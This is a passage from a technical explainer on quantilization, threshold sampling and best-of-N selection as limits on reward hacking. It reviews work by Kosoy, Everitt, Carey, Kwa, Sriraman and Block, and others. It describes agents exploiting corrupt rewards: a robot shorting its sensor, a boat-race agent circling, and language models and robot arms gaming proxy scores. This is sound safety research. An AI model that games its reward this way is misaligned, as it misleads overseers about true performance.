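As with plans, the worst case is exactly rk, so the quantilal policy maximises E[U] − rk. This is the quantilizer's guarantee with r in place of 1/q.

If human traders hold a large short position on 1% of days, an agent with r = 10 can hold one on at most 10% of days. This limit does not depend on the number of days.

If the agent could move to any state at will, the best policy would be ordinary quantilization with states in place of plans, but usually it can't. A trader can't sell a large holding without first buying it, for example, so visiting one state more often may require visiting another more often too. The quantilal policy therefore has no description as simple as "draw from the top 1%".

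The policy can always be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and the time, not on how the agent got there. Any policy that uses memory can be replaced with one that, in each state and at each time, takes every action as often as the original did on average. The two policies spend the same share of time in every state, so they have the same reward and the same worst-case penalty. If later steps are discounted by a constant factor per step, the agent can use the same rule at every step. But it may have to choose at random, which a maximiser in this setting never needs to do.

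Finding the policy is a linear programming problem. The unknowns are r and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The rules for moving between states, the limit Z_A(s) ≤ r × Z_P(s) and the quantity to maximise are all linear in these unknowns. Kosoy first showed that an algorithm can approximate the policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then proved that the exact policy can also be computed in polynomial time.

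In this sense, a quantilal policy isn't much harder to compute than a maximiser's. But the size of the problem includes the number of states, and a trader who can hold 0 to 10 units of each of 20 shares has about 7 × 10²⁰ possible portfolios. The calculation also requires the probabilities of moving between states, which a real agent would have to learn.

Assuming that harm is a sum of penalties on states excludes any harm that depends on their sequence. A trader who sells heavily on ten scattered days spends as much time in the state "selling heavily" as one who does so for ten days in a row, so no penalty on that state can represent the harm if only the unbroken run is ruinous. Removing the agent's memory can even cause this kind of harm. A human trader might always stop after three days of selling, while an agent that can't tell how long it has been selling sells on the same share of days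 but sometimes continues for ten in a row.

Designers who know about this danger can add a counter to the state. People almost never reach the state "tenth day of heavy selling in a row", so the limit on r keeps the agent out of it nearly all the time. To cover sequences that nobody has thought of, designers would have to put the entire history into the state. This brings back the whole-plan limit, but two choices a day for 250 days produce about 10⁷⁵ histories.

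### Corrupted rewards

Kosoy's guarantee depends on a prior policy that does little harm on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that have only a reward signal and no human behaviour to start from. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the state is *corrupt* if the two differ. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

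If the reward observed in any state could be corrupted in any way, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. The true rewards might be the exact reverse of the observed ones, and a policy that does well under one set of rewards does badly under the other. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, how much less true reward the agent gets than the best policy would. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

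Treating the observed reward as evidence about the true reward doesn't solve this. Such an agent still seeks the state whose observed reward seems to be the best sign of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes will reveal it. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with at most two corrupt states in which this agent's regret is nearly the highest possible.

A threshold sampler can do better if at most k of the n states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. The last condition means that for every x between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − x of the states have a true reward of x or more. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

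The sampler visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least τ, and stays there. At least (1 − τ)n states pass. At most k of these are corrupt, with a true reward of 0 in the worst case, and the rest have a true reward of at least τ. The average true reward is therefore at least

τ × (1 − k/((1 − τ)n)).

Raising τ improves the uncorrupted states that pass but reduces their number, which makes a corrupt state likelier. Writing x for 1 − τ turns the expression into

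1 + k/n − x − (k/n)/x,

which is largest when x = √(k/n). The best threshold is therefore τ = 1 − √(k/n), and since no agent can average more than 1, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(k/n))².

| Corrupt states, k/n | Best threshold | Highest chance of choosing a corrupt state | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.36 |
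| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

This is the one-shot bound with a uniform prior over states. The prior probability of a corrupt state is k/n, the pass rate is at least √(k/n), and dividing the first by the second gives the third column. As with any uniform prior, the result depends on which states the designers count as separate.

The theorem also relies heavily on high true rewards being common. If they are rare, most states above a high threshold may be corrupt.

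Everitt and colleagues use a boat-racing game as an example of when sampling might work. An agent in the game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. They speculate that a sampler would have to give up only about that much score to choose among many winning routes.

### Why softmax gives no such guarantee

Many reinforcement learning agents choose partly at random. A *softmax* agent gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated value. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just under 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With 100 actions, a softmax agent ends up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, however random its choices are. The threshold sampler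 chooses between the two states with equal probability, so it ends up in the corrupt one half the time.

This comparison is a little unfair to softmax, since the softmax agent chooses among actions and the threshold sampler among states. A threshold sampler that drew from the 100 actions would also end up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, so the difference in the example comes from what each agent chooses among.

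Softmax has another weakness, even when the unit stays the same. If an agent weights each plan in the original trading example by P(a) × e^(U(a)/10), it crashes the market 66% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a sampler with a threshold of 5. If the crash earned 200 instead of 100, the softmax agent would choose it almost every time, while the sampler's rate would stay at 0.1%, because the sampler doesn't give plans more weight for exceeding the threshold by more.

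### Policies that share a corrupt state

In most tasks an agent can't collect a high reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies instead of states. Drawing at random from the policies with high observed reward can fail if many of them exploit the same corrupt state. Suppose 990 of the robot's 1,000 high-scoring policies get their reward from the same shower, which they enter and leave in different ways. The robot then has a 99% chance of drawing a policy that relies on the corrupt reward, even if the shower is the only corrupt state in the house.

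Everitt and colleagues fix this by giving each policy a set of states that supply its reward. The sets don't overlap, and together they cover as many states as possible. The agent then picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy whose set contains it.

Suppose one policy gets all its reward from one state, and another gets the same total in equal parts from nine other states. The agent follows the second policy 90% of the time and the first the rest of the time. If one of the ten states is corrupt, the agent loses a tenth of its reward on average, whichever state it is. It loses everything 10% of the time if the corrupt state is the one used by the first policy, or a ninth of its reward 90% of the time if the state is one of the other nine.

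The method is only a theoretical construction, as its inventors say, because the agent must first estimate the value of every policy. A grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies alone. The guarantee is also weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling, because no state then contributes much to its average reward.

Everitt and colleagues prefer to give the agent better information about rewards, and use sampling only when that isn't possible. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. If the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2k different states, and at most k of them give corrupt information, a majority vote always gives the true reward.

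### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues also tested the simpler sampler, which picks a state and stays there, in a simulated grid of 25 tiles where the agent could move or stay put. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four good tiles had a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared the sampler with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action, and with a softmax version of Q-learning. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table shows the average true reward, with the standard deviation between runs for the samplers.

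| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Sampler, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Sampler, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Sampler, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three settings because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The samplers' observed rewards were similar, but their true rewards were usually much higher.

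Results vary widely between runs because the sampler draws only once. In most runs it either settles on a good tile and gets 0.9 at nearly every step, or settles on the corrupt tile and gets nothing. Drawing again every thousand steps would give each run roughly the average result, but nearly every run would also spend some time on the corrupt tile. That would be worse for a harm that needs to happen only once.

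The differences between thresholds are harder to explain. No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds accept the same tiles. A sampler that chose uniformly among them would average 0.45 with one good tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four good tiles are close to these figures, but with one good tile, 0.133 and 0.049 are far too low to be chance over 100 runs. Something in how the agents learned or acted must have favoured the corrupt tile, though the paper doesn't identify the cause. These two results are therefore not evidence that high thresholds are dangerous.

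For one corrupt tile in 25, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and a guaranteed true reward of 0.64. That guarantee doesn't apply here because most tiles have a reward of only 0.1. The experiment mainly confirms that choosing randomly between good tiles and a bad one is better than always choosing the bad one.

### Carey's experiments with human demonstrations

Carey ran a harder test in 2019 on three standard simulated tasks, using human play as the prior and a proxy reward that differed from the true one. For each task, he ranked recordings of human play by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy reward.

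In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible, but the proxy reward was how far right the car was at each step. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the proxy reward was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy reward was the game's own score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

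| Task | Recordings | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at higher q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers got more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. Plain imitation also beat the maximiser, and in two of the tasks it beat the quantilizers as well. In those two tasks the benefit came from copying people, and selecting the recordings with the highest proxy reward reduced the true reward.

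Hopper was different because people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so the top 1% of recordings were better examples to copy. Carey had expected quantilization to do best in Video Pinball. The hidden reward there is never positive, which makes it the only one of the three tasks where his theory gives a guarantee. It didn't do best there, perhaps partly because the top 1% of 380 recordings is only about four games, which is very little data for a network that has to learn pinball from images of the screen. Carey trained each quantilizer only five times, so small differences between the agents may be due to chance.

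The experiments also mix the two units of choice, because Carey selected whole recordings but trained his networks to predict one action at a time. The networks can therefore combine parts of different plans. Suppose half of the selected traders buy oil in January and sell it in June, while the other half sell in January and buy it back in June. A network that looks only at the date will sell in both months a quarter of the time, though none of these traders did.

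If the harm is a sum of penalties on states, this mixing does no damage as long as the network sees the full state and imitates perfectly. The network then spends as much time in each state as the selected people did, by the same argument that makes Kosoy's policy Markov. But the network can produce harmful sequences of actions that appear in none of the recordings. Small imitation errors can also accumulate, since each one may take the agent further from anything people demonstrated.

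The later experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues used a penalty instead of a threshold. Kolb's proposal is closer to a direct test of satisficing. It would adapt soft Q-learning, which already keeps an agent near a prior, and the simplest version would mainly add a smooth cap on the total reward. With a capped reward alone, an agent could still take extreme measures to make sure it reaches the cap, but the prior would make those measures unlikely. Kolb suggests trying this on tasks with planted flaws and in training small language models, where a larger reward model would stand in for true value. The proposal reports no results.

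## Threshold sampling from language models

Developers can limit selection in a language model without further training by drawing several answers to a prompt and deciding which one to use. The model that writes the answers, called the *reference model*, is the prior. The proxy reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network that scores each answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers, with a label for the one that people preferred. The limits on harm are still relative to the reference model, so they offer little protection if that model is unsafe.

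### Best-of-N and its density ratio

The usual method is best-of-N: draw N answers from the reference model, score them all, and return the one with the highest score. Suppose a harmful answer has probability p under the reference model and outscores every other answer. Best-of-N returns it whenever it turns up among the N draws, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ Np.

An answer with a lower score can lose to another draw, so its chance of being picked is even smaller. The density ratio is therefore at most N. The same limit holds for any rule that picks one of N draws, because the rule can only pick an answer the model wrote.

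Best-of-100 has the same worst case as a quantilizer with a pass rate of 1%, but it selects less efficiently. If a fraction u of the reference model's answers rank below a given answer, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N × uᴺ⁻¹. A quantilizer with a pass rate of 1/N multiplies it by N if the answer is in the top 1/N and by zero otherwise.

| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
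| Limit on the density ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Average percentile of the answer | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Chance of an answer from outside the top 1% | 37% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

The more important difference is that extra draws make best-of-N selection stricter, while they only help a quantilizer locate the top 1% more exactly. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 with best-of-N multiplies the permitted harm by a hundred, even if the developers only meant to use spare computing power.

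### Why true quality rises and then falls

Best-of-N suffers from the optimizer's curse, since the reward model tends to overrate the top-scoring answer. The earlier example with bell-shaped errors showed that this alone needn't make answers worse. Quality falls when the reward model is less reliable among the answers it scores highest. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) gives a recent example, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. As N rose towards 48, the chosen answers' reward kept increasing while their accuracy declined.

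In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the reference model's answers, is at most ε². They show that overrated answers can then lower the true reward of best-of-N by up to roughly √N × ε.

An example with ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1 shows where the square root comes from. A reward model can overrate one answer in 100 by 0.1, or one answer in 10,000 by 1, and still meet the limit, because the average squared error in both cases is 0.0001, which is ε². If the overrated answers also get the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time in the first case, and so does best-of-10,000 in the second. Drawing 100 times as many answers therefore makes the possible loss 10 times as large.

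More draws also have a benefit, because they make it likelier that at least one answer is good. Let C be the *coverage* of some good policy: the average density ratio, over that policy's own answers, between it and the reference model. If R is the highest possible reward, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most about

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √N × ε.

The first term shrinks as N grows and the second grows, so an intermediate N is best. Even at that N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while Huang and colleagues show that another method can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

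In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that true reward under best-of-N sampling has at most one turning point as N grows, so it might rise then fall, fall then rise, or keep moving in one direction. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are good if they rank between the 50th and 99th percentiles or between the 99.99th and 99.9999th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then gives these results.

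| N | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 10,000,000 | under 0.1% |

This is "Goodhart's rollercoaster" again. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once from the bottom of the ranking to the top, which may well be the most common case. But someone who saw quality collapse between 10 and 1,000 draws couldn't rule out that it would recover with more draws and then collapse again.

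Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for this single turning point. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, works out how true reward would change with N, and finds the N where true reward stops improving. Developers might get the true scores from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every answer. No such sample exists when nobody can recognise the harm.

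### A regularised best-of-N that turns out to be a quantilizer

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, look for a method that doesn't get worse as it draws more samples. Unlike the 2025 paper, which Block also worked on, this one judges a system by its *win rate*, the chance that its answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. The reference model's own win rate is 50%. They argue that win rate suits reward models better than average reward does, because developers train these models on comparisons. The resulting scores have no natural scale, and doubling them all doesn't change which answer wins.

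They penalise a system for the probability it gives to answers beyond M times what the reference model gives them:

E_M = Σ max(A(*a*) − M × P(*a*), 0), summed over all answers.

The system should then maximise its average proxy reward minus R × E_M, where all scores lie between 0 and R. The paper proves that the exact solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which is the reference model conditioned on scoring in its own top 1/M.

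Moving probability onto an answer already at its limit, M × P(*a*), raises the average score by at most R per unit moved. It also adds a penalty of R per unit, so exceeding the limit never improves the score net of the penalty. When no answer is over its limit, the penalty is zero, and the system only has to maximise its average score within the limits. Taylor's quantilizer does this by filling the highest-scoring answers to their limits first. If the penalty weight is below R, exceeding a limit can improve the net score, and the solution can be more complicated.

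In practice, the developers draw N answers and pick one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 100 and N = 1,000, they pick from the ten best. This is the batch procedure described earlier for estimating a quantilizer's threshold, and its density ratio never exceeds M for any N.

Sriraman and Block also say that the batch procedure's distribution differs from the exact one by at most 1/N, but this can't be right in general. With M = 100 and 100 draws, the procedure is best-of-100, which returns an answer outside the top 1% in 37% of cases. That rate is still about 12% with 1,000 draws and about 1% with 100,000. The 1/N bound does hold for the loss in win rate as judged by the reward model, which is what their main theorem needs, and the cap of M doesn't depend on that bound.

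### The two regret bounds

Let ε now be the *pairwise error*, which is roughly how often the reward model and true quality disagree about which of two answers from the reference model is better. Compare each method with any good policy π\*, and write E_M(π\*) for the part of that policy that lies beyond the limit M. Leaving out constant factors, Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most

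- N × ε × log(1/ε) + E_L(π\*) for best-of-N, where L = N/log(1/ε),
- M × ε + E_M(π\*) + 1/N for the quantilizer.

In the first bound, more draws increase the damage from the reward model's mistakes, while in the second, N appears only in the term 1/N, which shrinks as N grows. The proof uses the same step as the original 1/q bound, treating disagreement between the reward model and true quality as the hidden cost. If the two disagree on a share ε of comparisons between typical answers, a system with density ratios of at most M can raise that share to at most Mε, whereas best-of-N can raise it to Nε.

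If the reward model gets one pair in a thousand wrong and M = 100, the error term is 0.1 whether the developers draw 1,000 answers or a million. For best-of-N, even without the logarithm, the error term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 1,000, where the bound no longer rules anything out. But one wrong pair in a thousand is very optimistic for open-ended questions. If the reward model gets one pair in ten wrong, Mε is already 1 at M = 10. The quantilizer may still do well then, since the bound describes the worst case, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

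In theory, the quantilizer also doesn't reach a higher peak than best-of-N. The same paper proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee for win rate. Developers still have to choose M, which is the same problem as choosing q. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where protection against extra draws isn't needed. If the judge instead compares the system's answers with another model's, the quantilizer's bound has the same form, but the last term becomes √(M/N), which takes far more draws to make small.

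None of the 35 references in Sriraman and Block's paper is to Taylor or to later work on quantilizers. Taylor wanted a safe way to use a powerful agent whose designers can't see the harm it might do. Sriraman and Block wanted to stop best-of-N from getting worse as N grows. Taylor's work and theirs reached the same algorithm because both asked how to maximise reward while keeping every density ratio under a cap.

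### What a win rate leaves out

In a win rate, a catastrophic answer counts as one lost comparison, just as a dull answer does. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers to chemistry questions contains working instructions for making a poison gas, and the reward model ranks all such answers in its top 1% because they are detailed and clear. A quantilizer with M = 100 would give these instructions in 1% of its answers, which would lower its win rate by at most one percentage point.

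So the new bound limits how often the system gives a worse answer, but not how much worse the answer is. Sriraman and Block prove this in an appendix, using a construction where the reward model gives the same top score to a share 1/M of answers, some worthless and the rest valuable. If M = 100 and a tenth of the top-scoring answers are worthless, the pairwise error is only about 0.001. Yet no method can guarantee to lose less than a tenth of a good answer's value, because the scores don't show which answers to avoid. If good answers become a million times more valuable, the loss also grows a million times, but the pairwise error doesn't change.

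Taylor's bound does limit the size of harm for this same sampler. If the reference model's answers do k units of hidden harm on average, the quantilizer's do at most M × k. But this requires an estimate of k, which developers can't get from comparisons, however many they collect, because the labels don't show whether a rejected answer was clumsy or deadly. Huang and colleagues measure average reward, which depends on how bad each answer is, but they assume that true reward lies between zero and a fixed maximum, which limits how much harm any single answer can count for.

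### A density-ratio cap compared with a KL penalty

Developers more often restrain a model with a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to maximise the reward model's score minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the original model. The KL divergence is an average over answers, so a huge relative change in the probability of a rare answer barely affects it.

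Suppose training raises one answer from a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 and scales all the others down slightly. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats.

The answer is now ten million times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a density ratio of 10 on every answer it accepts, so its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. That is fifteen times the other model's, even though no answer has become more than ten times as likely. A limit of 1 nat would forbid the quantilizer and allow the other model. Capping the density ratio also limits the KL divergence, which is an average of the log ratio, but a KL limit places no useful cap on the ratio.

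In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. The policy raises the total probability of answers that score above some very high level t to a constant divided by t.

For example, if a fraction 1/t³ of the reference model's answers score above t for every t ≥ 1, their average score is 1.5. Each policy in the table raises the average to about 16.5.

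| Level t | Share above t, reference model | Share above t, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 10⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10¹³ |

The most extreme policy has the smallest KL divergence. It gives its usual answers 99.999% of the time, so it is hardly any better than the reference model, and its high average comes from a few answers that may be worthless or harmful. A threshold sampler could reach the same average only by accepting the top 1/1,331 of answers. Its KL divergence would be 7.2 nats, and its density ratio would be 1,331, compared with ten trillion for the extreme policy.

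This advantage disappears when the tails are light. If the share above t were e⁻ᵗ, the policies in the first and last rows would each require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it games the reward, and how severely. Under a fixed KL limit with heavy-tailed errors, the AI can earn more reward with little extra KL by gaming more severely, and once the average reward is high, it gives up answer quality before it gives up gaming.

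They found no sign that the reward models of the time had this problem. They tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model scored too highly. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. A stronger search might find something worse, and they expect that heavy-tailed errors could appear in future sources of reward.

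Capping the reward model's score would prevent the extreme case. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent's actual profits are heavy-tailed, so clipping its reward would make it insensitive to huge losses as well as huge gains. A threshold sampler can score plans by their full expected profit and ignore only how far a plan exceeds the threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, though, it still does no better than the prior at very high thresholds.

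### Other ways to restrain best-of-N

Several other methods also sample from the reference model and select by score, and their density ratios can be compared directly. Developers choose the settings β and λ in the table, and soft best-of-N uses scores between 0 and 1.

| Method | How it picks an answer | Limit on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Highest score of N | N |
| Quantilizer | At random from the top N/M of N | M |
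| χ² method | Weight rises in a straight line above a cut-off | about R/β |
| Soft best-of-N | One of N, with weight e^(λ × score) | N or e^λ, whichever is smaller |
| Best-of-Poisson | Highest score of a random number of draws | the average number of draws |
| Caution | Highest of N after a penalty for unfamiliar answers | N |

Huang and colleagues proposed the χ² method, InferenceTimePessimism, which maximises average proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference model. In the solution, each answer's density ratio is (U(*a*) − ℓ)/β, or zero if its score is below the cut-off ℓ. The algorithm draws N answers to estimate the cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It then goes through draws one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its ratio. Its loss doesn't grow with N, and with the right β it matches the best possible guarantee for average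 reward. A KL penalty would make the ratio exponential in R/β, so rejection sampling could take exponentially many draws.

Unlike a quantilizer, the χ² method keeps favouring higher scores above its cut-off. In the trading example, a β of about 11 and a threshold of 5 both give the crash a density ratio of 10, so both agents crash the market once in a thousand runs. But the threshold sampler's expected reward is 5.1 and the χ² method's is only 1.6, because the crash's enormous score uses up the permitted ratio and skilful trading becomes only 1.3 times likelier than before. The example is a little unfair to the χ² method, since real reward models seldom produce one score so far above the rest. But for win rate, Sriraman and Block prove that the χ² method's shortfall can be any number of times larger than the quantilizer's, even with the best β.

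Huang and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and science questions. The next table shows how much accuracy changed, relative to a single answer, when the method could draw 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. It covers the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-N | χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
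| GSM8K | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH (harder problems) | 1.4 billion | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| MATH | 7 billion | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The χ² method avoided most of the damage from the weak reward model. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The researchers also used the best β for each test, which favours their method over best-of-N with a fixed number of draws. They suspect the gap is small because each answer is either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal.

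Soft best-of-N picks one of the N draws at random, giving more weight to higher scores. In the earlier example, softmax gave no protection against a crash with an enormous profit. Khalaf and colleagues avoid that problem by replacing each score with its percentile, which limits how far one score can exceed another. In an experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the proxy misleading only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. From about 50 draws onwards, a well-tuned soft best-of-N earned around 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also tested reward models trained on noisy preferences. When these were at odds with true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the scores and sample from the unmodified reference model.

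Their other method, Best-of-Poisson, draws 1 + N samples, where N is a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. The resulting distribution is very close to what RLHF with a KL penalty would produce if the reward were the percentile score. At equal average scores, the two distributions' KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. With percentile scores, even a KL penalty gives a modest density ratio, about μ + 1 for the highest-scoring outputs. The enormous ratios in the heavy-tailed example therefore depend on how the reward is scaled as well as on the penalty.

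Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that the χ² method holds back all unusual answers equally, including good ones. They lower the scores of individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat its prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. The final score is the reward minus a multiple of that error. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on three tests, first the best result for any N and then the result at N = 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K.

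| What selects the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward and familiarity | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, developers would have done best to ignore the reward model. Familiarity seems to work partly by favouring answers in the required format. For one question, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong and ignored the format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first. A more accurate predictor was no better at this, apparently because it also learned to predict strange answers well.

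This approach uses information about which high scores look suspicious, whereas Taylor's theorem assumes designers don't have that information. Where the suspicion is justified, the approach should beat a blind draw. But the density ratio can still be as high as N, and a harmful answer in familiar, well-formatted prose gets no penalty, so the chemistry instructions could easily pass this check.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) changes the proxy instead of the selection, using a preference model that compares answers in pairs. The method draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities chosen to do as well as possible against the strongest opposing choice. Its worst-case error is proportional to the preference model's error, and a matching lower bound shows that this is essentially the best possible. Because the method still picks one of N draws, its density ratio can reach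 N unless a further limit is added.

### Selecting a robot's movements

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N on a simulated robot arm, with tasks that included handing over objects and working near simulated human hands. The reference model, π₀.₅, turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision it proposes N short movements, and a simulator predicts what each would do and scores it equally on safety and progress. The researchers then put errors into this simulator by adding 10 centimetres of noise to object positions, or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

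| Tasks and simulator | N | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, accurate | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60, with errors | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Moving a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Across all tasks, selection still helped, but the errors removed most of the safety gain. The last two rows show harm from larger N, but the researchers chose them because the effect was strong there. The banana results also come from only ten attempts at each N.

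The individual decisions explain the harm better than these totals do. Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that rejects every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe and takes the one with the most progress among the rest. With noisy positions, this rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. More candidates gave the search more chances to find an unsafe movement that looked safe and scored well. A rule that uses only the simulator's predictions can't reject such a movement for being unsafe.

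Soft best-of-N helped somewhat. At N = 75 with the weak arm, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With noisy positions, it improved each measure by only about 1.5 percentage points, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. Refitting the weights on safety and progress raised safe completion at N = 75 from 70% to 86% on the hardest human-safety tasks with the over-responsive arm, but it made results worse across the held-out test tasks with the weak arm.

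The experiments did not include a random draw from the best-scoring movements. If 0.1% of the movements that the simulator accepts as safe are actually unsafe, a random pick from the top-scoring tenth would be unsafe at most 1% of the time, whether the robot considered 50 movements or 5,000. But that limit applies to each decision separately. The robot chooses a new movement every five steps for up to 200 steps, so the chance of at least one unsafe movement over 40 decisions could reach 40%.

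## Choosing among acceptable plans by a rule instead of by chance

A threshold sampler draws at random among the passing plans even when its designers could tell some of them apart. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks designers should use what they know about the plans. He thinks they should give a powerful agent a limited target but use explicit safety criteria to choose how it meets that target. Random choice protects people only if harmful plans are rare enough among the acceptable ones, and he doubts that they are.

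Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a largely volunteer project that designs *aspiration-based* agents. These agents must not maximise any function of the state of the world, and people should write their decision rule by hand so that training can't turn them into maximisers. This excludes agents made of one large neural network, so the designs don't apply directly to language models.

### Aiming at a value

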